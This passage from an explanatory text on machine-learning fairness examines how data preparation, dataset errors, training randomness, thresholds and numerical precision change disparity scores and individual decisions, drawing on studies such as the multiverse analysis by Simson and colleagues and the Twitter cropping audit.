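The removal test examines one step at a time, but steps can also affect one another. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, therefore tried all 61,440 combinations of nine design choices. Their models used US census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 to predict who had public health insurance. The choices included which features and racial groups to leave out of training, how to bin age and income, how to encode categories, which of four learning algorithms to use, and where to set the cutoff for decisions. Psychologists developed this approach, called multiverse analysis, to find out whether a result depends on a researcher's arbitrary decisions.

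Simson and colleagues measured disparity by the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. When there were several racial groups, they used the largest gap between any two. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the largest possible gap.

The disparity scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Most models had similar F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value), and F1 correlated only weakly with disparity (0.15). Developers who looked only at performance could have ended up with almost any disparity score. A low disparity score isn't enough to recommend a model either, since a model that rejects everybody scores a perfect 0.

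A few choices accounted for most of the variation:

| Choice | Share of the variation in disparity |
|---|---|
| How to split the data into training and test sets | 37.5% |
| The split and the cutoff in combination | 31.3% |
| The cutoff alone | 8.1% |
| Any other choice or combination | Under 1% each |

People could be divided purely at random, or so that the training and test sets had the same proportions of insured people, of racial groups, or of both. Few developers would expect this choice to matter more than the learning algorithm. The effect of the cutoff depended on the split. Classing only the lowest-scoring 10% of people as uninsured produced the least fair models when the split preserved the proportion of insured people, but the fairest on average with every other split.

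### How much depends on very small groups

Very small groups could explain this pattern. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data, and the two smallest together made up 0.33%. In a test set of 30,000 people, 0.01% would be three people. If only one of them has public insurance, the group's true positive rate is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the model classifies that person correctly.

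If the cutoff classes 90% of people as insured, the true positive rate in the large groups will be around 0.9 or higher. If the model classifies that one person correctly, the small group barely differs from the others. If it doesn't, the gap is about 0.9 or more. The measure takes the largest gap between any two groups, so this gap becomes the score for the whole model. A different split puts different people in the test set, which would explain why the split matters so much and why its effect depends on the cutoff.

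Simson and colleagues don't report how many people from each group were in the test set, so this explanation is an inference. They repeated the analysis with five other random seeds and found that the same choices mattered most, which rules out one unusual split as the cause. But if the cause is a handful of people, the split would matter with any seed. Recalculating the scores without groups of fewer than, say, 30 people could settle the question. If the spread shrank sharply, most of it would be noise from tiny groups.

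In the second part of the study, Simson and colleagues kept each model and its predictions the same and changed only the evaluation. They compared either all racial groups separately or white people with everyone else. They either kept or excluded the groups that developers might have left out of training. They also used either the full test set or one of six parts of it, such as only US citizens or only people in San Francisco. This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate each model.

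For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.8% they ranged from 0 to 1. One model with typical variation scored 0.64 under the original method and a perfect 0 under another. A developer could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a convenient evaluation, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

Small groups probably contribute even more to this spread. Testing only San Francisco shrinks every group, while combining all the minorities into one group hides the extreme rates of the smallest. Readers therefore shouldn't take the 94.5% as the likely range when comparing two large groups. The employer's 500 men and 300 women would give much steadier results. But the employer could still pick a convenient evaluation, so it should choose the groups, records and measure before anyone sees the scores, and publish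 the number of people in each group.

Leaving small groups out of the test data makes the scores steadier, but then nobody checks how the system treats those people. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reports that fairness studies often omit minority groups and fail to document preparation choices that affect their results. It is better to collect more test records for those groups, or to review their cases individually until there are enough.

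Running every combination takes less computing than it sounds. When Simson and colleagues analyzed a random 1% of their results, about 600 models, they identified nearly the same important choices as in the full set. An employer with three ways to handle blank dates, two encodings, two sets of bins and three cutoffs would have only 36 combinations to try. It should use the results to identify which choices need a good reason, because picking the combination with the best fairness score would be another form of fairness hacking.

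### Errors in the standard datasets

Researchers usually test fairness methods on a few public datasets, which others have already prepared. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) names Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as the most widely used and finds serious problems with all three.

German Credit covers loans made in southern Germany from 1973 to 1975. One column combines sex and marital status. A code in that column covers both women who are or have been married and single men, although the original documentation assigned each code to one sex. The corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), states that sex cannot be recovered from the data.

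In the feature-selection example, Biswas and Rajan compared "women" and "men" in German Credit two years after the correction, so at least one of their groups must have contained both sexes. The mistake in the description of the codes didn't alter the features the model learned from, so the 1.1% and 3.6% can still be accurate for the two groups as coded, but they are not evidence about women and men.

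The example has other weaknesses. If it used the same 30% test share as the main experiments, each test set had 300 people, and the two percentages together represent fewer than 11 of them. The two German Credit pipelines with these preparation steps were right 64% and 66% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 loans in the data were good. The removal test's results on German Credit therefore need confirmation from better data, though these weaknesses don't undermine the method itself.

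The error in ProPublica's COMPAS file came from one rule in a preparation script. ProPublica wanted to know who reoffended within two years, and its criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so it should have left out everyone assessed after April 1, 2014. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* explains that the script kept anyone who had been observed for two years *or* had reoffended within two years. Among people assessed after the cutoff, it therefore dropped those who had not reoffended and kept 998 who had.

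ProPublica's finding about error rates held after the correction because false positive rates depend only on people who did not reoffend, whom the script had handled correctly. The extra reoffenders had higher-risk scores about as often as the other reoffenders (62% against 63%), so the false negative rate barely changed. Removing the extra reoffenders lowered the positive predictive value from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants.

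The difference between the two groups' predictive values thus grew from four points to six. Northpointe had relied on this kind of measure, so the error affected its case more than ProPublica's. The company had analyzed the same file without noticing the problem. A count of reoffenders and non-reoffenders by assessment date would have revealed it, because everyone in the file assessed after April 1, 2014 had reoffended.

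Even without such errors, results from one dataset may not apply to another. In *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), Simson, Fabris and colleagues prepared 44 datasets with the same software and trained 5,440 models to compare seven methods of reducing disparities. Many of the methods changed the scores by no more than 0.01, and none was consistently the best. How well a method worked depended partly on how easily the other features predicted the protected attribute. An employer should therefore test even a successful method on its own records before relying on it.

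### Filtering text for language models

Developers of large language models also drop records, but on a far larger scale. They use automatic filters to remove web pages that seem hateful, sexual or badly written. Some filters are lists of forbidden words, and others are models that score each text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented in the remaining text. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which tests 16 filters on African American Language, notes that a widely used word list removes a disproportionate amount of text in that dialect.

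In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. A list of hateful words flagged slightly fewer of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7%). The difference between filters was even larger for sentences about Central Americans, of which the sexual-word list flagged 99.3% and one of the scoring models flagged 0.4%.

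These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group are flagged, 8 of them by the word list, and 100 of 1,000 sentences about another group are flagged, 50 of them by the word list. The word list's rate among flagged sentences is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, but it removes 8 sentences about the first group and 50 about the second. The study shows that the filters treat groups differently within the flagged text, but not how much text about each group they remove overall.

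Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of these sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so this share may not hold for flagged text in general. All four filters missed 2,948 sentences in which a separate safety model found toxic or similarly harmful content.

Few developers could afford to train a large language model twice just to run the removal test on a filter. But they can count how often the full collection mentions each group before and after filtering, and have people read a random sample of what the filter removed.

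## Training: equally accurate models that decide differently

Suppose the employer has settled every preparation choice, and a developer trains the hiring model on Monday and again on Tuesday, using the same code and records. Both versions are 82% accurate on the test set, but Monday's gives Ana a score of 0.62 and Tuesday's gives her 0.58. The threshold for an interview is 0.60, so she gets one only if the employer uses Monday's version.

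### What changes between two runs

A neural network's adjustable numbers, or weights, start at random values. The training program goes through the records in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. It usually shuffles the records before each full pass, or epoch. The starting weights and the shuffling depend on the random seed, so a developer can repeat them by fixing the seed.

Even then, two runs can differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips (GPUs), on which developers train most neural networks, split long sums among many small processors, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary. Qian, Pham and colleagues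 add in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* that software libraries choose some basic operations while the program is running. A different library or chip may also round differently. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because every adjustment of the weights builds on the one before.

### How far equally accurate models can disagree

Equally accurate models can decide differently about the same people, which is called predictive multiplicity. This happens because the data and the accuracy target leave many models equally acceptable, and which one training produces depends on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this cause underspecification.

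Two models making yes-or-no decisions disagree on a person only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on 10 of 100 applicants, they disagree on no one when those are the same 10 people, and on 20 people when their mistakes don't overlap. Two hiring models that each make 144 mistakes on a test set of 800 people could therefore disagree on as many as 288 of them, or 36%.

With more models, the choice among them can affect everyone. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with four groups of 25 people and four simple models, each wrong about a different group. All four models are 75% accurate, yet each of the 100 people would get a different decision from one model than from the other three.

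Marx and colleagues then searched for such conflicts in ProPublica's COMPAS data. They found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was used. These figures are worst cases, because the researchers looked for the models whose predictions differed most.

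### Data order and group disparities

Small changes in individual decisions can add up to a large change in a disparity. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated which source of randomness affects disparities most. They trained a small neural network to predict income from US census records and averaged the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. They ran the training 50 times with new starting weights and a new data order, 50 times with only new weights, and 50 times with only a new order, keeping the training and test records the same.

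Changing only the data order made the disparity vary about as much as changing both the order and the starting weights, while changing only the weights made it vary far less. The researchers also followed each run from epoch 100 to epoch 300. Among runs with the same data order, the disparity rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. Among runs with the same starting weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. Results were similar on two other tasks (0.89 and 0.92 with the same order, 0.01 with different orders) and with a larger network (0.92 and 0.00). Overall performance varied much less than the disparity throughout.

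The last batches before training stops seem to have a disproportionate effect. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished networks for one more epoch on the same records, but arranged the final batches to contain a chosen ratio of high-earning to low-earning women. A one-to-one ratio reduced the disparity about as well as established methods, while a one-to-three ratio increased it. Neither ratio changed overall performance much. A developer could therefore worsen a disparity without altering any records, and an accuracy test would barely detect it.

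High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and predictions for them changed between epochs almost twice as often as predictions for any other group. This suggests that an employer should expect the least stable decisions for the groups it has the fewest records of. Learning methods other than neural networks also involve chance. For example, a random forest combines many decision trees, each trained on a random selection of the records.

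### The same seed on different runs and chips

To isolate the effect of software, Qian and colleagues trained networks 16 times with each of 27 published methods, keeping the seed, data order, starting weights and hardware the same. In the most extreme case, the demographic parity difference ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. With another method, one run met a 20% limit on a related measure with a result of 17.9%, while another exceeded it with 20.4%. For some methods, the results varied by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer can't tell how large the variation is without repeating the training.

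Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, kept the seed and data order fixed and trained on four types of GPU. On a set of face photos, the loss for each ethnic group changed between chips, by up to 0.034 for white people, the largest group, and up to 0.122 for the smallest. To check whether group size was responsible, they took a balanced set of pictures of animals and vehicles and removed four-fifths of the ships. The effect of the chip on ships rose from 0.017 to 0.046. Some of the variation they attribute to hardware may be variation that Qian and colleagues would also have seen between two runs on one chip.

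### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It predicts whether someone will return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. Staff had been labelling these outcomes by hand, which was slow because the legal rules are complicated. For example, returning to prison for a crime that predates the first sentence does not count.

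Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a program and corrected it until its labels matched those of researchers at the Catalan justice department. This gave them 17,542 labelled releases, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's training data. They trained new scoring models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019:

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
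|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| New models (average of ten) | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest risk given by any of 78 new models | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. It is more informative here than plain accuracy, because a model that predicted no reoffending would classify 71% of people correctly. The new models missed far fewer reoffenders and had smaller gaps in error rates between groups, but they wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not reoffend, up from 5%. The labels don't account for all of these changes, since the new models also used a different learning method and gave errors about reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal total weight.

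To measure how much the choice of model matters, Singh and Castillo adapted a statistic called self-consistency from Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. It is the chance that two models picked at random agree about a person. For B models,

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × (models that say yes) × (models that say no) ÷ [B × (B − 1)]

If 7 of 10 hiring models select Ana and 3 reject her, her self-consistency is 1 − 42/90, or 0.53. A value of 1 means every model agrees, and a value near 0.5 means her result is close to a coin toss. The calculation doesn't need a label, so it works for new applicants, but the models can all agree and still be wrong.

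Cooper and colleagues retrained a random forest 101 times on resampled COMPAS records. About half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. The Catalan models agreed much more often. Singh and Castillo collected 78 with similar accuracy and similarly small gaps in error rates, and the models' average self-consistency was 0.91. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people.

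Average self-consistency could have been far lower. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 10 of 100 people, for 100 mistakes in all. Agreement is lowest when the mistakes are spread evenly, so that each person gets one wrong prediction and nine right ones. Then 9 of the 45 pairs of models disagree about each person, and average self-consistency is 80%. If all ten models are wrong about the same 10 people, it is 100%. By the same reasoning, 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the new models in the table, could have an average as low as 54%.

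Singh and Castillo's models stayed far above this because they tended to be wrong about the same people, even though they gave quite different weights to the features. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold. The researchers suggest that their extra requirements, such as not letting progress in rehabilitation raise anyone's risk score, limited which models could qualify.

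The contrast with COMPAS may come partly from the method. Cooper and colleagues resampled the training records for each model, which adds variation, while Singh and Castillo trained all their models on the same records. The 91% is also an average over the models they happened to find, so a deliberate search for conflicting models might find more disagreement. For about 30% of people, the 78 models did not all give the same decision.

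### Is arbitrariness a wrong or an opportunity?

Cooper and colleagues argue that when retrained models split evenly on how to decide a person's case, training has not justified either decision. The harm is greater if these cases are concentrated in one group. Marx and colleagues think that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. More data may reduce the problem but won't remove it. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable with finite data.

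Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, see both a problem and an opportunity in having many equally accurate models, because a developer can choose among them for other qualities without giving up accuracy. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies making decisions about housing, jobs or credit should have a duty to search for a less discriminatory model. This proposal builds on US disparate-impact law, under which a plaintiff can respond to a company's business defense by showing that an equally effective alternative has a smaller disparity.

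A smaller disparity is a good reason to prefer one model over another, but it doesn't explain why Ana was the one who lost her interview. The employer could address that separately by referring applicants to a recruiter when the models disagree about them. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that combining models and letting them abstain reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. It remains a question whether human reviewers would pass a model's arbitrariness on to applicants.

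Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the models' risk scores, on the principle that doubt should favor the accused. This cut false positives from 43% to 28% but raised missed reoffenders from 17% to 31% (last row of their table). The rule suits punishments better than job interviews, because an employer can't interview everyone whom at least one model would select.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

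Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a company can defend its disparity as the unavoidable result of different base rates only if its model is very accurate. In the hiring test set, a perfect model would select the 250 men and 120 women with good ratings, or 50% and 40%. Selecting another 30 women would equalize the rates and add 30 mistakes, for an accuracy of 96%. A model that is 82% accurate is far below that limit, so a model with equal rates could match its accuracy. But the calculation uses the correct answers, so it does not show that anyone could find such a model in practice.

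Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search, in which they retrained a model up to 100 times on resampled records. They picked the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data and measured its gap on another. On the Adult census records, the gap was smaller than the average across the retrained versions by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1.0 for random forests. The random forests also became slightly better at the task, while logistic regression became worse. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, the search brought no reliable improvement. The gains on Adult are small compared with the hiring model's gap of 18 points, so the employer may well achieve more by changing its label.

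### When the best-looking run is just lucky

The main objection to such a search is that the selected version may have won by chance, just like a version chosen for its high test score. Suppose ten versions of the hiring model all have a true gap of 18 points. With 500 men and 300 women, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 3.5 points, so the smallest of ten independent measurements would average about 13, and the employer would report an improvement that did not exist.

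Cavus (2026) warns in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* that a developer can also exploit this choice deliberately, picking among legitimately trained models to steer the decision about a particular person while the overall figures still pass an audit.

Testing on new data protects against choosing a model that looked best only by chance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that cross-validation does not prevent this, because the analyst still chooses and checks the model with the same records. On German Credit, the model that looked best in Laufer and colleagues' search was also the best on new data less than 2% of the time, hardly better than picking one of the 100 at random. On Adult, it was the best between 37% and 73% of the time. A company that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves less discriminatory,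 and Laufer and colleagues argue against penalizing the company for that.

### Retraining as a test

The employer should choose its groups and measures first, then train the model perhaps 20 times with different seeds and run every version on the same people. The results might look like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 500 | 300 |
| Selected by all 20 versions | 220 | 80 |
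| Rejected by all 20 versions | 220 | 160 |
| Decision depends on the version | 60 (12%) | 60 (20%) |

The tester would report this table with the lowest, middle and highest value of each disparity, for example a gap in selection rates of 13, 18 and 22 points. The tester would also report the number of runs, because the range tends to widen as runs are added. The range reflects only the randomness of training, so each figure still needs a confidence interval to account for the limited number of people tested.

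A flip is a decision that changes when only the seed changes, and the number of flips between such runs is a noise floor for other experiments. If changing the seed typically flips 40 decisions, a preparation step that changes 45 may have had little effect of its own. When 20 runs would take too much computing, testers can compare successive epochs of a single run instead. Ganesh and colleagues found that disparities in their networks varied about as much across the epochs of one run as across 200 separate runs.

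If the employer wants the version with the smallest gap, it should use the validation set to choose it, then measure that version once on records that played no part in the choice. This year's applicants can serve as those records for selection rates. To confirm true positive rates, the employer has to set aside some rated employees from the start or wait a year for new ratings.

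## From score to decision: thresholds, number formats and serving software

Even after the employer has chosen one version of the hiring model, Ana's result depends on where the employer sets the threshold and how a computer calculates her score. Her score of 0.62 is only 0.02 above the threshold of 0.60. A tiny numerical error can change the outcome for someone who scores 0.599, but not for someone who scores 0.90.

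### How a threshold enlarges a small difference

Suppose the scores of two groups each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. Group A averages 0.52 and group B averages 0.50. The curves overlap by about 92%, so on a chart the groups would look almost the same. Their selection rates depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Difference | Impact ratio |
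|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57.9% | 50.0% | 7.9 points | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 21.2% | 15.9% | 5.3 points | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 9.7% | 6.7% | 3.0 points | 0.69 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 turns a pass under the four-fifths rule into a failure, although nobody's score has changed. A higher threshold leaves only the upper ends of the groups' score curves, where a small shift between the curves makes a large relative difference in selection rates. The gap in percentage points shrinks at the same time, so the tester should calculate both the ratio and the gap at every threshold the employer might use, including a higher one for a year with more applicants.

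An employer could instead interview the 50 highest scorers. The number of interviews then stays the same, but each person's result depends on who else applies. If a software change wrongly adds 0.02 to every score, more people pass a fixed threshold, but the top 50 stay the same.

### Twitter's photo crops

The strictest cutoff selects only the highest score. Twitter used this rule from 2018 to crop photos. A model trained on records of where people look gave each point in a photo a "saliency" score, and the program centered the crop on the highest-scoring point. In 2020 users complained that the cropping favored white faces over Black ones. One user ran 92 trials, but in a sample that small, chance alone can easily move the result by ten percentage points.

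Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a larger test at the company. For each pair of groups, they joined a random celebrity photo from one group to a random one from the other and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times. An unbiased model would pick each group 50% of the time. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the model picked women over men 58% of the time and white people over Black people 54% of the time. The racial gap was larger among women (57%) than among men (52%). The largest gap was between white women and Black men, with the model picking white women 63.5% of the time.

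Saliency scores for different people in a photo usually differ only slightly, but the person with the highest score is always chosen. In the example of groups A and B, an employer that drew one person from each group and always took the higher scorer would choose the person from A about 56% of the time. If it chose at random, with chances proportional to the two scores, it would choose the person from A about 51% of the time. Repetition makes the effect stronger. If two people in a widely shared photo score 0.51 and 0.50, every viewer sees only the first person. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the highest value. They left measuring its size to later work, so the study doesn't show how much of the 58% came from the rule rather than the scores.

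They also scored each photo separately and then compared the highest scores. The preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank, so joining the photos had changed the scores. Yee and colleagues suggest that lighter skin stood out more against the mostly dark backgrounds, but call this speculative. A tester who checked faces one at a time would have missed the disparity that users saw.

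Choosing crops at random, with probability proportional to their scores, would have reduced the problem, but two copies of the same photo could then have been cropped differently. Twitter instead concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people", so it stopped using the model for photos of standard shapes and showed them in full.

### Why a fixed model can give different scores

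A trained model can give the same application different scores, even though its weights no longer change. A neural network calculates a score by multiplying and adding millions or billions of numbers, so the rounding errors that can make two training runs differ also affect its scores.

The size of the error depends partly on the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number and keeps about seven significant digits, while BF16 uses 16 bits and keeps two or three. Between 0.5 and 1, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/256. If a program stored the final scores in BF16, a score of 0.5998 would become 0.6016, and a rejected applicant would get an interview. FP8 uses 8 bits, and some formats use 4, which can distinguish only 16 values. Quantization, which converts a model to a format with fewer bits, saves memory and often time, but it can change the weights as well as the arithmetic.

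A score can also depend on the serving engine, the software that loads a trained model, collects requests and returns the results. To keep the chip busy, the engine often processes several requests as a batch. A different batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers, so Ana's score may depend slightly on how many other applications arrive with hers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that even changes that should be lossless in theory can alter a language model's output through numerical error.

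### When an error changes a decision

Let *s* be the score from a reference calculation, *t* the threshold, and δ the error that another way of running the model adds. The employer selects everyone whose score is at least *t*. A decision can then change in two ways:

selected becomes rejected: s ≥ t > s + δ

rejected becomes selected: s < t ≤ s + δ

In the first case, δ is negative and larger in size than the distance from the score down to the threshold. In the second, δ is positive and at least as large as the distance up to it. Both cases therefore require

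|s − t| ≤ |δ|

Ana's score is 0.02 above the threshold, so an error of 0.01 in either direction can't change her result. An error of −0.03 would lose her the interview, but an error of +0.03 would only move her further above the threshold. A decision can flip only if the error is at least as large as the score's distance from the threshold and moves the score toward it. The size condition alone lets the tester put an upper limit on the number of flips without any labels. If no error exceeds 0.001 in size and 20 applicants score within 0.001 of the threshold, at most 20 decisions can change.

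Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, use this condition to explain why errors can affect groups differently. A group will have more flips if more of its members score near the threshold or if its errors tend to go in one direction. They found an example in a small neural network that predicted employment from census records. On an Apple chip, the default setting cut off digits instead of rounding them, which changed 31 of 75,763 decisions, all from rejected to selected. Among the 71 people just below the threshold, 27 of the 38 men and 4 of the 33 women moved above it. They present this as an illustration of the mechanism, because 31 flips are too few to establish a disparity.

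### The same model on different systems

Their main experiment kept the model, records, threshold and testing program the same and varied how computers ran the model. The records covered income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. Besides three conventional types of model, Zhang and Chu tested a language model with 4 billion weights (4B). It read each record as text, and its score came from the relative probabilities of two answer words. They counted how many of its 204,204 decisions differed from those it made with very precise 64-bit arithmetic:

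| How the model ran | Decisions changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32, on three GPUs | 0 | 0% |
| TF32, on two GPUs | 41 and 39 | 0.02% |
| BF16, in two engines | 586 and 448 | 0.3% and 0.2% |
| FP8, in the engine vLLM | 3,654 | 1.8% |

Strict FP32 gave identical decisions on chips from NVIDIA and AMD, so changing hardware doesn't necessarily change anyone's result. TF32 is a faster setting that shortens numbers before multiplying them. Developers may use it without knowing, because the software library TensorFlow turns it on by default on recent NVIDIA chips. Similarly, vLLM runs 32-bit models in 16 bits by default. A tester therefore can't tell from the format named on a model's file which arithmetic produced the scores.

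The two chips running TF32 changed almost the same number of decisions, but only about 22 decisions changed on both. Outside the mortgage data, the overlap was no greater than chance could explain. Two systems can therefore change the same number of decisions but affect different people.

The clearest change in a group comparison came from a larger model with 24 billion weights (24B). It classified 20,000 people as employed or not, and Zhang and Chu set a limit of 5 percentage points for the gaps between men and women:

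| How the 24B model ran | Selected | Gap in selection rates | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | 44.7% | 5.67 | 5.15 |
| BF16 in vLLM | 46.1% | 5.16 | 4.64 |
| FP8 in vLLM | 54.4% | 4.17 | 3.94 |
| FP8, selecting as many people as strict FP32 | 44.7% | 5.41 | 4.81 |

The model failed both tests with strict FP32 and passed both with FP8. With FP8 it also selected 54% of people instead of 45%, because the scores shifted but the threshold did not. When Zhang and Chu kept selection at 45% with FP8, the gap in selection rates was over the limit again. The equalized odds gap stayed under the limit, but that change was so small that it could be chance. They conclude that the audit result depended on how the model ran, and that FP8 "is not shown to be fairer".

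An employer that switched its own model to FP8 could reset the threshold to bring the number of interviews back to normal, but that wouldn't restore every applicant's original result. On the hospital data, switching the 4B model to FP8 changed 822 of 19,938 decisions when the threshold stayed fixed. Even when each version flagged its own top 10%, FP8 dropped 232 hospital stays from the list and added 232 others.

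### How much the audit results depend on arithmetic

None of the ways of running the models changed a result under the four-fifths rule. Changing only the arithmetic didn't change any result in the planned, unweighted tests either. When Zhang and Chu weighted the census records to represent the population, using TF32 raised one gap from 4.999 points to 5.01 on one chip and 5.03 on another, just over the limit.

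The pass-or-fail results that did change were already statistically uncertain. For the 24B model, strict FP32's gap in selection rates had a 95% interval from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the sample could not show whether the true gap was above 5. The other changed results were similar:

| Models | Changed where the interval included the limit | Changed where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model, logistic regression and small neural network | 6 of 17 | 0 of 43 |
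| 24B model | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

This pattern held at the thresholds Zhang and Chu had fixed in advance. At a threshold they tried later, FP8 turned a failure into a pass even though the original interval, 6.5 to 8.1 points, was entirely above the limit. They also split the first row's results only after seeing them, and the uncertain results were naturally the ones closest to the limit.

Zhang and Chu say their study does not show that ordinary changes in numerical precision routinely reverse audits. They chose the 5-point limit as a diagnostic, and it has no legal standing. The census and mortgage records came from one state and one year, and the models were small or not trained for these tasks. The 4B model was barely better than chance at predicting readmission and classified almost nobody as employed. The researchers observed no real hiring or medical decisions.

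Retraining the small neural network with a new seed had a larger effect, changing 6 of its 60 audit results. Most developers know that a retrained model needs a new test, but a company might switch engines after an audit without realizing that the audited decisions have changed.

### Measuring the noise floor

Comparisons between a quantized model and the original often involve more than a change in number format. The two versions may also run in different engines, on separately started servers and with different batches. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured these effects separately in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, using two models from Cloudflare that choose one answer from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making.

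To find the effect of quantization, they ran the original and quantized versions in the same engine on the same 2,400 questions and counted the flips. To find the noise floor, they restarted a server with identical settings and counted again. They also changed the engine, the batch size and one mathematical routine in turn. Where a cell in the table has two figures, the first is for the engine llama.cpp and the second for vLLM:

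| What changed | Flips, 9B model | Flips, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart only, llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart only, vLLM (16-, 8- and 4-bit versions) | 0, 5, 20 | 4, 0, 22 |
| Engine | 6, 8 | 16, 13 |
| Batches of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Mathematical routine | 10 | 14 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 21, 51 | 25, 39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 139, 139 | 84, 136 |

Restarts alone flipped up to 0.92% of decisions, while quantization to 4 bits flipped 3.5% to 5.8%. The 4-bit effect clearly exceeded every source of noise, but some 8-bit effects did not. For example, the 21 flips in the 9B model are hard to distinguish from the 20 that a restart caused in another version. Testers could miss the change shown in the row for the mathematical routine, because the software selected the routine based on which optional packages it could load and did not report which one it used.

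One restart is not enough to establish the floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 4-bit vLLM version of the 27B model three times. Two runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the remaining run on 22. Restarting changed who was affected, but the number of flips compared with the original model hardly changed, at 137, 139 and 137.

As the flip condition predicts, most flips occurred where the original model was less certain. The 9B model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions, and these accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the version. But one 4-bit version also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original had been at least 90% confident.

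These figures come from two related models on one type of machine, with few restarts, so an employer cannot use them as a standard noise floor and has to measure its own.

### Changes that accuracy hides

Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran 31,275 questions with known answers and sorted the flips by their effect. Changes from one wrong answer to another make up the rest of each total:

| Version | Flips | Got worse | Got better | Net change in correct answers |
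|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 8-bit, vLLM | 374 | 193 | 129 | −64 |
| 9B, 4-bit, llama.cpp | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | −114 |
| 27B, 4-bit, llama.cpp | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | −6 |
| 27B, 4-bit, vLLM | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | −202 |

In the third row, accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points, even though 436 correct answers became wrong. These comparisons include a change of engine as well as quantization, but changing the engine alone flipped only 156 answers.

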